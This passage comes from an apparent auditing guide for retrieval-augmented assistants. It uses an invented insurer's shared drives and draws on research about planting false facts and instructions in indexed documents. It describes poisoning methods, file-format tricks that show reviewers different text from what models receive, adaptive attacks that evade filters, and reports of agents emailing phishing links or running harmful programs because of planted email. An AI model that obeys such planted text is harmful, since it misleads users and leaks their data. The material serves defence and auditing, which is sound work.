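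Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on." The other cases support this view. Zenity got past OpenAI's check on web addresses, and Måløy got past both a redesigned feature and a new model at Microsoft.

Måløy goes further and argues that a filter faces the same problem as the assistant. It has to read the text to judge it, and it needs to be about as capable as the model it protects to recognise a clever attack. This is a good argument against relying on detection, but it does not apply to every defence. A rule that blocks all images from outside servers would have stopped the data leaving in GeminiJack, however the outsider worded the instructions. No such rule would help against Måløy's attack, which puts a wrong number in the employee's own report without needing to send any data out.

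Defences against planted instructions also do nothing about false facts, such as the fake broker's limit on storm damage. Keeping outsiders' files out of the index protects against both.

### How to audit a shared drive

The inventory already lists each connector's path and the identity it reads as. The auditor now adds whether the connector includes files from outside the organisation. For Google's connector, this means checking the cross-domain setting and both lists of filters. The auditor should not use the assistant's search to compile the inventory because, according to Google Cloud, Drive makes only 1 MB of text from each file searchable and skips very large PDFs.

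The settings also show what the assistant can do. Google's connector can create, change, share and delete files if an administrator allows it, which makes the assistant another indirect writer. The administrator should turn off any action that nobody needs.

The next step is to list everything the organisation shares with outsiders. On Google Drive, the auditor can use the log of Drive events. Drive also marks files with an "External" label, but the label is a poor substitute for the log. Google says the label does not appear when outsiders have access through one of the organisation's own groups, so the auditor has to check each group's members. The label always appears on files that a service account can open. If a connector's service account had access to a whole folder, every file in it would carry the label, and it would be hard to pick out the ones that outsiders can open.

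A sharing report may cover only the organisation's own files, so the auditor separately lists indexed files whose owner has an outside address. The index's author field can help, since both of the insurer's drive connectors fill it in. But the field records only who created the file, so it won't show an outsider's edit to an employee's document.

The auditor needs to separate editing links that work for anyone from those that work only for staff or named people. View-only links open to anyone belong in the leak audit. When staff close an open editing link, they should also compare the current text with earlier versions, because closing the link does not undo changes already made. The auditor should also list OneDrive file requests, which let outsiders add files to a folder they cannot see.

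Finally, the auditor lists every guest who can add or edit files, with the date of their last sign-in and the employee who invited them. Guests who have been inactive for a year rarely need access, but their accounts are still a risk because whoever now controls a former supplier's email may be able to sign in as the guest. On Google Drive, a company can end access for a whole supplier by removing it from the list of trusted domains. Google says the supplier's staff are not notified when they lose access, so the company may want to warn any who are still working on something.

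Changes to Drive's sharing settings can take up to 24 hours to take full effect, and Google may alternate between the old and new settings in the meantime. A test during this period can wrongly suggest that the change has failed or that it is fully in effect.

### The insurer's sources C and F

The auditor can now complete rows C and F. The details are again invented, and each document appears in only one of the counts.

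| Check | C: procedures folder | F: staff drives |
|---|---|---|
| Service | SharePoint | Google Drive |
| Connector reads as | One employee | Service account acting as an administrator |
| Who can get answers from it? | Every user of the assistant | Employees who can open the file |
| Files that outsiders own | 0 | 1,200 |
| Files that anyone with a link can edit | 50 | 300 |
| Other files that named outsiders can edit | 250 | 200 |
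| Total that outsiders can write to | 300 of 6,000 | 1,700 of 18,600 |
| Indirect writers | Authors of outside files that staff use with Copilot | None found |

Outsiders can write to 5,900 of the 39,600 documents in the index (just under 15%), including the 3,900 from the claims form and the repair partner.

F holds more of these documents, but C is more urgent because its text can reach customers. The 250 files that named outsiders can edit are in one subfolder, which the insurer opened to 12 building contractors as guests. Seven of the contractors have not signed in for over a year. The insurer removes those seven, closes the 50 open links, moves the subfolder to its own site and connects that site as a separate source. It also reconnects the rest of C through an application's identity, so that the assistant can check who may read each procedure.

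For F, the insurer turns off external sharing for all staff and blocks files coming in from outsiders. These changes stop outsiders from using the 300 open links and from sharing new files with staff. The insurer then creates one shared drive with external sharing on, a method Google describes for companies that want to keep outside work in one place. The insurer moves the 200 files there that specific outsiders still need to edit. Employees who need one of the 1,200 outside files can ask for a copy, which someone who knows the subject reviews first.

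The auditor waits two days, one for the settings to take effect and one for the daily sync, and then checks that the 1,200 files have left the index. The index now holds 38,400 documents, and outsiders can still edit 4,350 of them, or about 11%. Staff also have to review the earlier versions of the 350 documents that had open links, because any of these documents could already contain an outsider's changes.

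## What a planted document can do once it is indexed

Outsiders can still write to 4,350 of the 38,400 documents in the insurer's index. The harm they could do depends on the subject. One false sentence about where to send a payment could be expensive, but a false leaflet has no effect if nobody asks about it. To judge severity, the auditor needs to know how often the assistant would retrieve a planted document and how often the model would then follow it. Researchers have measured both since 2024, and their results range from almost never to almost always.

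### The result from 2024

In February 2024, Zou and colleagues published PoisonedRAG, which they describe as the first knowledge poisoning attack on RAG. They tested it on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches and 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages for answering them. They planted five texts for each question they attacked, and the system gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer to 97% of those questions. The five texts for a question made up only about 0.0002% of the passages.

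Each planted text had one part to get it retrieved and another to supply the false answer. The design used both because a text that only repeats the question ranks very high but contains no answer for the model to copy, while a persuasive false statement may rank too low to reach the model. This structure matters to an auditor because some filters check for it.

The 97% is an attack success rate, the share of attacked questions that get the attacker's answer. Few users ask those questions, so an assistant could get 97% of them wrong and still answer almost every user correctly.

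### Genuine documents compete with planted ones

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks under the same conditions, with GPT-4o-mini answering each question from the five highest-ranked passages. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of the attacked Natural Questions, compared with 97% in 2024. The 2024 test used PaLM 2, which was no longer available, and the researchers think the change of language model explains most of the difference. Across ten models from several companies, the success rate ranged from 54% to 76%.

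PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% when researchers added five genuine, relevant passages for each attacked question, and to 3% when they added more. In the original collection, the search returned only one correct passage for most questions, which left four places for planted text. In the enlarged collections, correct passages took more of the places and gave the model better evidence.

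The most persistent attack in the benchmark, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), focuses on making each planted text effective by itself. Its success rate on Natural Questions fell from 88% to 50% after the smaller addition and to 20% after the larger one. On MS MARCO, a collection of Bing searches and web passages, it succeeded 44% of the time after the larger addition.

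Chang and colleagues found a similar effect on retrieval. For each question, they measured how closely the fifth-best genuine document matched it, because a planted document has to beat that score to enter the top five. On MS MARCO, that score averaged 0.75 when their attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. The size of the collection made no visible difference to its vulnerability, even between 36,000 documents and 8.8 million.

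For an auditor, the number of genuine documents that answer each important question is therefore a better guide to protection than the size of the index. The insurer may have dozens of documents on windscreen claims but only one that gives the deadline for reporting storm damage, which makes the deadline the easier target. Removing duplicate documents could remove some of the protection they provide. However, the benchmark's extra passages were all close in meaning to the attacked questions, so ordinary company documents would probably protect less well.

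### Whether the assistant retrieves the text at all

Chang and colleagues planted one document per question in 11 public collections, using 100 questions from each. Each document contained a general instruction unrelated to the question. Without tuning, none reached the top five results. After the researchers tuned the documents for retrieval, nearly all reached the top five in most collections, and usually more than 80% did in the two hardest. Tuning a document for one question cost as little as $0.21.

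The zero applies to off-topic instructions and is no guide to false facts. A false statement about the storm damage deadline is already on topic, so it starts with a much better match. The tuned results are also limited, because the attacker could query the same embedding model as the target system. When the researchers tuned a document on one model and tried it on another, retrieval ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the pair of models. They also did not test reranking or hybrid search (which combines keywords with vectors), though many companies use one or both.

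Real systems also split documents into chunks, and users phrase questions in their own way. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies overstated the danger by using documents too short to split. If a chunk boundary falls in the middle of a planted text, each half may be too weak to be retrieved or to sway the answer. The researchers split documents into chunks of 128 tokens (words or parts of words), retrieved three chunks per question, and planted one text per question. On questions about the Harry Potter books, the best earlier attack changed 54% of the answers given by Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Rewording the questions reduced the success of earlier attacks by another 40–50%.

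Hu and colleagues then trained a language model to write planted texts that work despite both problems. Their attack succeeded on 88% of the same questions, and rewording reduced this by only 7%. The texts averaged 31 words. Reranking lowered the success rate to 78%. Changing the chunk size made little difference, so an auditor should not count chunking as a control, even though it weakens attacks that are not designed for it.

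Hu and colleagues also suggest that website owners use the method to protect their pages from unauthorised copying. A company that collects those pages without permission could then index false statements the owner had planted.

### How many documents an outsider needs

A contractor who can edit one file may get only one chance to plant a false answer, whereas anyone can submit five letters through a web form. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore allowed one planted document per question, which presented the false answer as a recent correction to an accepted fact. The researchers tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 100 questions from each of three collections.

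The success rate was 86–91% on Natural Questions, 74–80% on HotpotQA (whose questions require combining facts from several passages) and 61–63% on MS MARCO. PoisonedRAG's success rate was 22–46% when the researchers limited it to one document.

The highest of these figures come from tiny indexes. For Natural Questions, the index held 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half of it was false. The MS MARCO index held 9,139 genuine passages, and planted documents made up about 1%. The 61–63% is therefore the better guide, though it too comes from a small sample of the full collection. The results also vary between runs. Llama 3 8B gave the attacker's answer to 88% of the Natural Questions in the main test, but to 71% in a separate set of runs with the same settings.

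The MS MARCO results show that planted documents retrieved less often can still change more answers if they are more convincing. With Llama 3 8B, PoisonedRAG's documents reached the top five for 88% of questions but changed only 37% of the answers, so the model followed them about 42% of the time when they were retrieved. ToxicRAG's documents reached the top five for 66% of questions and changed 62% of the answers, so the model followed them about 94% of the time. Both rates are approximate because the researchers counted any planted document as a hit, including one meant for another question.

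Retrieving more passages can keep a single planted document from changing the answer. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 50 passages per question and varied the number of planted PoisonedRAG texts. One text changed no answers, two changed 47% and five changed 66%.

| Study | Collection | Model | Planted per question | Attacked questions answered wrongly as planned |
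|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, 2024 | Natural Questions, 2.7 million passages | PaLM 2 | 5 | 97% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same | GPT-4o-mini | Apparently 5 | 62% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same, with extra relevant passages | GPT-4o-mini | Apparently 5 | 11%, or 3% with the larger addition |
| Chang and colleagues | Natural Questions | Llama 2 7B | 1 | 58% |
| Hu and colleagues | Harry Potter questions | Llama 3 8B | 1 | 88% |
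| Lu and colleagues | MS MARCO sample, 9,139 passages | Four small models | 1 | 61–63% |
| Bin Munir and colleagues | Natural Questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 0% |

"Apparently 5" is an inference from the perfect retrieval scores that some attacks got in the benchmark. Those scores are possible only if the number of planted texts equals the number of passages retrieved.

Results differ between rows because of the attack, the competing documents and the number of passages retrieved, as well as the model, so averaging them would be misleading. Most of the models are older or smaller than the ones companies use in late 2026. Zhang and colleagues found that a Claude model from 2025 resisted several attacks better than its rivals, so newer models may do better, but an auditor cannot assume this without testing the company's own assistant.

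### When the planted text is an instruction

Planted instructions worked better than false facts in the benchmark's original collection. A simple planted instruction made GPT-4o-mini give the attacker's answer to 94% of the attacked Natural Questions. Adding five relevant passages per question reduced the rate to 16%, because the instruction then rarely reached the model.

The damage depends on what the assistant can do. Chang and colleagues built an email assistant on a public archive of messages from the energy company Enron, chose ten common questions and planted one email for each. When the user asked an ordinary question, GPT-4o followed the planted email and sent a phishing link to everyone in the address book in more than 90% of trials. It ran a harmful program in only 2–4% of trials.

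When the researchers divided the work among several agents, however, GPT-4o ran the program in up to 80% of trials and sent out private login keys. The researchers suggest that the agent running the program received only a request from another agent it trusted, not the email that led to the request. Auditors should therefore test the whole system, because a model that refuses a harmful step when working alone may carry it out when working with other agents.

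### Filtering passages after retrieval

Some defences check the retrieved passages before the model answers. Because they need no access to the sources, a company can use them even on a partner's files. Simple defences do little. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, rewording the question left PoisonedRAG's success rate at 62%, and a filter for unnatural text lowered it only to 60%. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with checks by a language model, reduced it to 5%.

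TRIS, from September 2026, combines three checks:

- The clustering check converts the passages into vectors with a different embedding model, sorts them into three groups and keeps the largest.
- The wording check removes passages whose opening words nearly repeat the question.
- The model check asks a language model to answer without any documents, then removes passages that clearly contradict its answer.

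The default version runs the clustering and wording checks on every question and adds the model check only when the results of those two differ. Bin Munir and colleagues tested it on 100 questions from each collection, with five planted texts per question.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer, no defence | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| Attacker's answer, with TRIS | 3% | 14% | 4% |
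| Correct answer, nothing planted and no defence | 76% | 74% | 82% |
| Correct answer, under attack with no defence | 33% | 13% | 32% |
| Correct answer, under attack with TRIS | 74% | 58% | 76% |

TRIS recovers about 95% of the lost accuracy on Natural Questions, 88% on MS MARCO and 74% on HotpotQA. The researchers did not report its accuracy with nothing planted, so the table does not show whether TRIS reduces accuracy when there is no attack. One test on Natural Questions gives indirect evidence that it does. The clustering and wording checks removed about 17 passages per question, of which only two or three were planted. With 50 passages to choose from, the model can often answer without the genuine ones that were removed, but if only one passage contains the correct answer, the checks may remove it.

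The defence worked less well when the attacker knew about it. Rewording the part of the text that matched the question got past the wording check and hardly affected retrieval. With no defence, these reworded texts succeeded on 45% of the attacked questions from Natural Questions. The clustering and wording checks reduced this to 32%, and running the model check on every question reduced it to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per answer. The researchers did not test an attacker who also knew which embedding model the clustering check used. In a small test with an attacker who knew about the defence, TRIS and TrustRAG performed about equally well.

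TRIS has two limitations that matter for the insurer. When the system retrieved only five passages, TRIS had too few to sort into meaningful groups, and the attacker succeeded on 85–93% of questions. Five is Bedrock's default, so the builders would have to raise the limit. The model check also depends on what the language model learned in training. When the researchers asked about events after the model's training, the check kept every passage. The same would probably happen with the insurer's own deadlines and prices, which are unlikely to be in a model's training data.

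In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) first train the retriever to rank altered passages lower. (Two unrelated projects have the same name.) The system then answers the question from all five retrieved passages, and answers it five more times, leaving out a different passage each time. If leaving out a passage changes the answer a lot or makes the model more certain, the system removes that passage as suspicious before giving its final answer.

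In tests on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, reported in July 2026, the attack succeeded 10.1% of the time with an ordinary retriever and 7.2% with the trained retriever when 10% of the sample was poisoned. Comparing answers reduced both rates to zero. The system needs six model calls before the final answer, compared with one call without the defence.

The filter can also remove a useful passage, because leaving out a genuine document with a unique fact also changes the answer. Kumar and colleagues measured how often the correct passage appeared in the top five. With the trained retriever, filtering reduced that rate from 31.9% to 31.4% at 10% poisoning, and from 31.8% to 27.4% at 30%.

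The zero success rate is weaker evidence for the filter than it looks. The planted passages were simple rewrites that rarely worked even without a defence, and the researchers did not test PoisonedRAG or an attacker who knew how the filter worked. Each condition also had only 33 to 190 questions open to attack. By a common rule of thumb, zero successes in $n$ attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about $3/n$, so the upper limit here ranges from 1.6% to 9%, depending on the condition. The researchers also expect the filter to miss two planted documents that agree, since removing either one leaves the other to support the false answer. An outsider who can submit several letters could easily plant two such documents.

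These filters are worth considering for sources that must stay open. If the company can close a source, doing so is safer than relying on a filter, because an attacker can adapt to a filter but cannot plant anything without write access.

### Estimating the number of wrong answers

Suppose an outsider has already planted a document. The auditor can estimate its effect as

$$W = Q \times r \times f \times d$$

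where $W$ is the number of wrong answers, $Q$ is the number of questions per day, $r$ is the share of questions that retrieve the document, $f$ is the share of those answers that follow it, and $d$ is the number of days until someone removes it.

In an invented example, the insurer's assistant receives 2,000 questions a day. Someone attaches a letter to the claims form that gives a false deadline for reporting storm damage. Half a percent of questions retrieve the letter, the model follows it 60% of the time, and the insurer removes it after 30 days:

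$$2{,}000 \times 0.5\% \times 60\% \times 30 = 180$$

The assistant retrieves the letter ten times a day and gives six wrong answers a day, for a total of 180.

The company can get $Q$ from its usage logs. For a cautious estimate of $r$, the auditor counts the past questions on the subject and assumes that a well-written document would appear for all of them. The published studies give only a rough range for $f$. The 60% lies between the 42% and 94% calculated from the ToxicRAG tests, which would give 126 and 282 wrong answers. $d$ depends on how soon someone notices. A company that has never found a planted document has no record to base it on and should use a long period, such as the time between audits.

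The estimate is too rough to predict losses but good enough to compare sources and controls. The next table applies several controls to the same 180 wrong answers, using the reductions from the studies.

| Control | What it lowers | Change | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let only the claims team get answers from the source | $Q$ | 2,000 questions to 100 | 9 |
| Add genuine documents on the subject | $r$ and $f$ | As in the benchmark, from 62% to 11% | 32 |
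| TRIS, attacker unaware of it | $r$ and $f$ | From 67% to 3% | 8 |
| TRIS without the model check, attacker aware | $r$ and $f$ | From 45% to 32% | 128 |
| TRIS with the model check always on, attacker aware | $r$ and $f$ | From 45% to 15% | 60 |
| Find and remove the document sooner | $d$ | 30 days to 3 | 18 |

The table leaves out closing write access and screening documents before indexing because both act before the stage the formula covers. If they work, the planted document never enters the index and the formula's result is zero.

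Restricting who can get answers from the claims letters works well here because most of the assistant's users do not need to read them. It does not slow the assistant down or depend on recognising an attack. It would not work for the policy wordings, which every customer needs.

The formula suits false facts better than instructions. At six successes a day, a planted instruction that makes the assistant leak data would probably succeed within hours of being indexed, and one success may be enough, so reducing $d$ from 30 days to 3 would hardly help. For planted instructions, the auditor should first check what the assistant can send, change or run, and remove any ability it does not need.

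### Rare questions with costly answers

When wrong answers are simply counted, a wrong opening time counts the same as a wrong bank account. If each of the 180 wrong answers about the storm deadline takes a $2 phone call to correct, the insurer pays $360 in total.

Now suppose a different document gives a false account number for paying a law firm. Only one question in 10,000 retrieves it, and the other inputs stay the same:

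$$2{,}000 \times 0.01\% \times 60\% \times 30 = 3.6$$

If each wrong answer sends a thief $5,000 on average, the expected loss is $18,000. That is 50 times the loss from the letter, even though the document causes only one fiftieth as many wrong answers.

Attackers have other reasons to choose rare subjects. An attacker who wants money will choose the question about the bank account, however seldom anyone asks it. The index may contain only one genuine document with the correct number, and planted text did best in the benchmark in that situation. Because so few people ask, nobody may notice the error for months, and $d$ could be far longer than 30 days.

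The auditor should leave some harms out of the money total. A hospital's assistant might answer two questions a week about a drug's dose, and one wrong answer could kill a patient. The auditor should ask the people responsible for each subject which answers could cause serious harm, and list those answers separately. Any source that could supply one of them moves up the ranking, whatever its estimated loss in money. For the worst cases, the assistant should send the user to the approved record instead of answering from a general index.

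### Ranking the insurer's sources

The auditor can now rank the four places where outsiders can still write. The calculations use invented inputs and assume one planted document per source. Each lists, in order, the number of questions per day, the share that retrieve the document, the share that follow it, and the number of days until it is removed.

| Rank | Source | Who can write | Calculation | Wrong answers | Costly answers |
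|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B: claims form letters, copied into A | Anyone | 2,000 × 0.5% × 60% × 30 | 180 | Claim deadlines, customers' bank details |
| 2 | F: shared drive for outside work | Named outsiders | 200 × 0.5% × 60% × 30 | 18 | Law firms' bank details |
| 3 | C: building contractors' site | Five contractors | 2,000 × 0.3% × 40% × 30 | 72 | None found |
| 4 | D: repair partner's files | Partner's staff and web agency | 2,000 × 0.4% × 60% × 7 | 34 | None found |

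D holds 3,000 of the 4,350 documents that outsiders can write to, but the auditor ranks it last because the insurer reviews new manuals and price lists before the connector reads them. The partner would also probably notice a wrong price within a week.

B comes first on every count because anyone can write to it, its estimate is the highest, and its letters contain bank details. An outsider can also submit several letters that agree with one another, which would defeat a filter like RAGuard. The insurer should move the copies out of A and let only the claims team get answers from them, which would reduce the estimate to 9. The bank details would still be a risk, because claims handlers are the people who would ask for them. Handlers should take account numbers from the customer's verified record, never from the assistant.

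F has the lowest estimate, partly because only employees who can open a file can get answers from it. The auditor still places F second because the insurer's law firms use the drive to share payment instructions. Moving those instructions to a folder that only the finance team can edit would put F below C and D.

C's estimate is higher than F's because its text can reach customers. The model would follow a document planted in the folder less often, because the folder also contains many genuine procedures on the same subjects. The insurer also knows all five contractors by name, so it could trace a false procedure to its writer more easily than a letter submitted through the claims form.

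Staff still have to review the 350 documents that used to have open editing links, which the ranking leaves out. They should start with those that mention payments or deadlines, because each extra day adds to $d$.

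## Screening documents before they can be retrieved

The insurer relies on people to review the repair partner's manuals and the outside files that staff ask to have copied. A reviewer opens each file in a program such as Word, Excel or a PDF viewer, but the model receives the text that the parser described earlier extracts from the file. The parser may pick up text that the viewer hides or skip text that it shows, so even a careful reviewer can approve a document that misleads the model.

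### Why a reviewer and a model can read different text

An Office file is a compressed package of parts that hold the main text, footers, comments, number formats and the positions of text boxes. Word, Excel and PowerPoint combine these parts using display rules from a specification of more than 5,000 pages. Extractors apply only some of the rules, and they differ in which ones. PDFs have a similar weakness. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) showed that a PDF built from standard features can show a person one text and give an extractor a completely different one.

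*The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on five popular loaders, the components that read files into a RAG system. The attacks used Word, HTML and PDF files, and either inserted content that a person would not notice or obscured existing content. They succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. The researchers also tested the attacks on six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants, and reported high success rates. The 74.4% is a share of test scenarios, so it doesn't measure how often a company's own loader would fail.

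*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, November 2026) tested ten widely used extractors for Office files. Li put a unique phrase in each place where a file can hold text, ran the extractors and searched their output for the phrases. In 31 places, at least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees when opening the file normally.

| File type | Places where an extractor included unseen text | Places where an extractor dropped visible text |
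|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 10 | 1 |
| Word | 4 | 8 |
| Excel | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 12 |

PowerPoint extractors mostly added text, such as speaker notes, hidden slides and words placed outside the slide, while Word extractors mostly dropped text, including footers, footnotes and text boxes. One of Li's test files was a pump manual with the maximum safe pressure, 80 psi, in its footer. An extractor that read only the main body missed the limit, and models given its output answered that the manual didn't state one.

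That failure can happen without an attacker, because a legitimate repair manual could also have its safety limits in the footer. An auditor can repeat Li's measurement on the company's own extractor, using one harmless test file for each format it accepts.

### The budget of 1,000,000 that looks like 1,000

In Li's spreadsheet example, a cell stores a budget total of 1,000,000. The cell uses an ordinary Excel format for showing amounts in thousands, so Excel divides the number before displaying it:

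$$1{,}000{,}000 \div 1{,}000 = 1{,}000$$

The reviewer sees $1,000 in the spreadsheet and approves the budget. But the cell's stored value is 1,000,000. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors output the stored value, and that figure then appears in the model's answers.

The file contains no hidden text and no instructions, so filters for either won't catch it. Comparing the extracted number with the stored one doesn't help, because they match. Li gave the extracted text to three current models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4), and all of them reported the larger figure in every trial. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the total against the individual items, but those were also a thousand times too large, so they added up correctly.

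Spreadsheets made without malicious intent can cause the same confusion. Li found that 7% of a sample of 917 real spreadsheets displayed a value materially different from the stored one. For example, a finance team might use a format that displays values in thousands under the heading "thousands of dollars", so that 1,000 on the screen means $1,000,000. The extractor would put that heading next to the stored value, 1,000,000, which a model could read as a billion dollars.

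Li built four more attacks, which hid text, left out visible text, changed the order of text boxes on a slide, or reversed a word's meaning with a hidden prefix. In October 2026, Li tried all five attacks on four chat assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot) and four coding agents. Each of the eight products failed all ten trials of at least one attack, and the attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 trials. The spreadsheet attack succeeded against seven products in at least nine of the ten trials on each.

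The way a product read the file mattered more than the model behind it. The attacks misled Claude's chat assistant in 80% of trials but Claude Code in only 24%, because Claude Code unpacked the files and inspected their parts. A model answering from an index normally cannot do this, since it receives only the chunks the extractor produced at ingestion. The products in Li's study read uploaded files, so the test that gave three models already extracted text is closer to how a RAG system works. All three models failed it, which suggests that switching to a better model would not solve the problem.

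### Reconstructing what a person would see

Li's defence, Prism, applies the display rules before it passes text to the model. It works in four steps:

1. Collect the text and numbers from all parts of the file.
2. Remove whatever the normal view hides.
3. Convert each stored number to the form that Excel would display.
4. Put the remaining text in order and join it together.

Prism outputs 1,000 for the budget and includes the pump manual's footer, which contains the pressure limit. These steps take about half a millisecond per file, compared with 63 milliseconds for markitdown, a common extractor from Microsoft.

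The specification doesn't settle some details, such as the position of a text box, which can depend on the program that draws the page. In those cases, Prism draws the page with two programs, has a vision model read both images, and compares the results. If they disagree, it flags the passage as ambiguous. This check takes about 12 seconds per file. In Li's sample, 99% of presentations, about 21% of Word documents and 4% of spreadsheets had text boxes that would need it. A thousand presentations would take a little over three hours, which is acceptable for an overnight job.

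Prism recovered the correct text in all five attacks and in 28 variants of four of them. When Li questioned the three models about the variants, all 84 answers based on markitdown's text were wrong, and none based on Prism's text were. Prism can also run alongside another extractor and report differences. When used this way, it flagged 5 of 193 harmless files (2.6%), and some of those five did contain text outside the visible slide.

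Li wrote both the variants and the defence, so an attacker with other ideas may evade it more often. Text half a point high got past the fast steps, and Li has not yet tested whether the image comparison would catch it. The fast steps also don't cover PowerPoint's text or Excel's charts and print headers. Prism doesn't support PDFs, encrypted files or pre-2007 Office formats, so the insurer would need another method for most of its letters and manuals.

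### What the other screening steps miss

A company can start by limiting the file types it accepts. Li notes that plain text and CSV files leave little room for stored and displayed content to differ, while Office files leave a lot. The insurer cannot refuse Word files and PDFs, but it does not need to accept encrypted files or old Office formats through its public claims form. This removes formats that the other checks cannot read, but it does not check the content of the files it lets through.

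For the remaining files, AWS suggests converting each document to plain text by turning it into a PDF, rendering the pages as images, and reading the text from the images with optical character recognition (OCR). White text on a white page disappears because it is not visible in the image. However, the result depends on the rendering program. Li found that one of Prism's two rendering programs misread the budget's number format, so the auditor should run the test files through this process too. AWS's OCR service reads six languages, so a company that receives letters in others would need a different tool.

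For web pages, a more direct approach is to delete hidden content from the page's code. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (a separate work from Castagnaro's, despite the title), built 6,200 pages resembling social media posts, planted instructions in them, and measured how often a model followed the instructions.

| Where the instruction was | No defence | Hidden content removed | Unusual characters removed | All defences |
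|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Removing hidden content roughly halved the average, but it barely affected attacks that used invisible characters or screen-reader labels. The 4.7% in the last column reflects more than screening, because "all defences" also includes a rule that the model must cite a retrieved passage for every sentence it writes. Of the attacks that still worked, 49% used instructions in plain view, which no filter for hidden content would remove. The filtering adds only about 3% to the processing time.

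Instruction detectors look for text written to give the model orders. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) compared several on generated one-page PDFs. PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, caught only 25% of the files with hidden instructions when run on extracted text, which no longer shows that the words were white, tiny or off the page. A detector that also examined the PDF's structure caught 971 of 973 such files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of flagged files that were malicious, was 0.960.

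That score would look worse in an ordinary company. A third of the test files contained hidden instructions. If only one letter in a thousand did, the same error rates would produce about one correct alarm and 40 false ones per thousand letters. Staff would still have far fewer letters to check, 41 instead of a thousand, but they may stop looking carefully after finding 40 harmless ones in a row.

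The detector also performed poorly on some hiding methods absent from its training data. For one of them, it scored the file with the instruction higher than its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Another model in the study scored perfectly, but it had learned to recognise traces left by the program that generated the files. If a vendor advertises a near-perfect detector, the auditor should ask how the vendor checked that it doesn't rely on such traces.

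AWS adds a check for encoded text. A language-recognition service gives a low confidence score when a document contains long strings of code, and AWS suggests sending documents that score below about 85% for further checks. In AWS's workflow, files arrive in one bucket, harmless files stay there, and suspicious ones go into a second bucket for human review. AWS describes no step that deletes the suspicious file from the first bucket or makes the connector wait for the verdict. A company that copies the design should have its connector read from a third bucket that contains only approved files.

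Human approval comes last because it is the slowest step. AWS expects human review to catch simple, visible attacks but considers it impractical to review every document in a large collection. Reviewers will catch more if they read the extracted text next to the displayed page. The system should then index exactly the text they approved, since an uploader may still be able to replace the original.

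The next table applies these steps to four kinds of planted content. The entries are judgements based on the studies above and assume the company accepts the file type.

| Planted content | Rendering and OCR | Instruction detector | Reviewer who compares page and extracted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | Usually removes it | May catch it | Should notice it |
| Number that displays differently | Corrects it if the rendering is right | Misses it | Should notice it |
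| Visible instruction | Keeps it | May catch it | Should notice it |
| False deadline in an ordinary sentence | Keeps it | Misses it | Notices only if they know the real deadline |

### Comparing figures with other documents

A program can recognise a false deadline only by comparing it with something else, and comparing embedding vectors does not work. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) changed a tax deduction in a passage from $22,500 to $72,500, and the vectors of the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.99983. The vectors reflect the passage's topic but hardly reflect the amount. Defences that group or filter passages by their vectors, including some that run at retrieval time, have the same weakness.

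RAGShield (a different system from ShieldRAG) finds each dollar amount or percentage in a document, works out what it describes, and compares it with the figures other documents list for the same thing. For example, if three documents list the standard deduction for a single person as $15,000 and a new one lists it as $15,500, RAGShield blocks the new passage because no other document supports its figure. It also has a calendar of when official figures normally change, and flags changes at other times.

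Patil tested RAGShield on 2,742 passages from five publications of the US tax authority, with 430 altered figures. It caught all of them, while a check based on vectors missed 82%. But every altered figure appeared in at least two places in the collection, so the system always had something to compare it with. When Patil wrote the figures in ways designed to avoid recognition, such as spelling them out in words, detection fell to 69%.

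The test for false alarms used 100 general passages that contained no government figures, so it doesn't show how often RAGShield would block a legitimate document with a new figure. That kind of false alarm is the most likely to annoy people who publish updates.

As a simpler version of this idea, the insurer can list the figures that would be expensive to get wrong, such as claim deadlines, payment limits and account numbers, with the approved value of each. A program then holds any new document that gives a different value until the person responsible for that subject has reviewed it. This protects only the listed figures, but the insurer can choose them using the earlier ranking of costly answers.

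### Recording who wrote each document

Provenance is the record of where a document came from and what has happened to it since. RAND's *Data Provenance* describes filters that use this record to restrict a RAG system to vetted documents. Because these filters don't depend on a document's wording, they can block a false statement that every content filter would miss.

The strongest form is a digital signature. The writer signs a file with a private key, and the ingestion program checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone changes the file afterwards, the check fails. An outsider who gains write access to the bucket can still add files, but the program rejects them because the outsider has no private key.

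A signature shows who signed a file, not whether its contents are true. Patil makes this point with a short proof. An employee with a valid key can change one number in a document and sign the altered version. The signature is genuine, so a system that checks only provenance accepts the file and gives no more protection against that employee than a system with no defence. The same argument applies to an outsider who steals a key.

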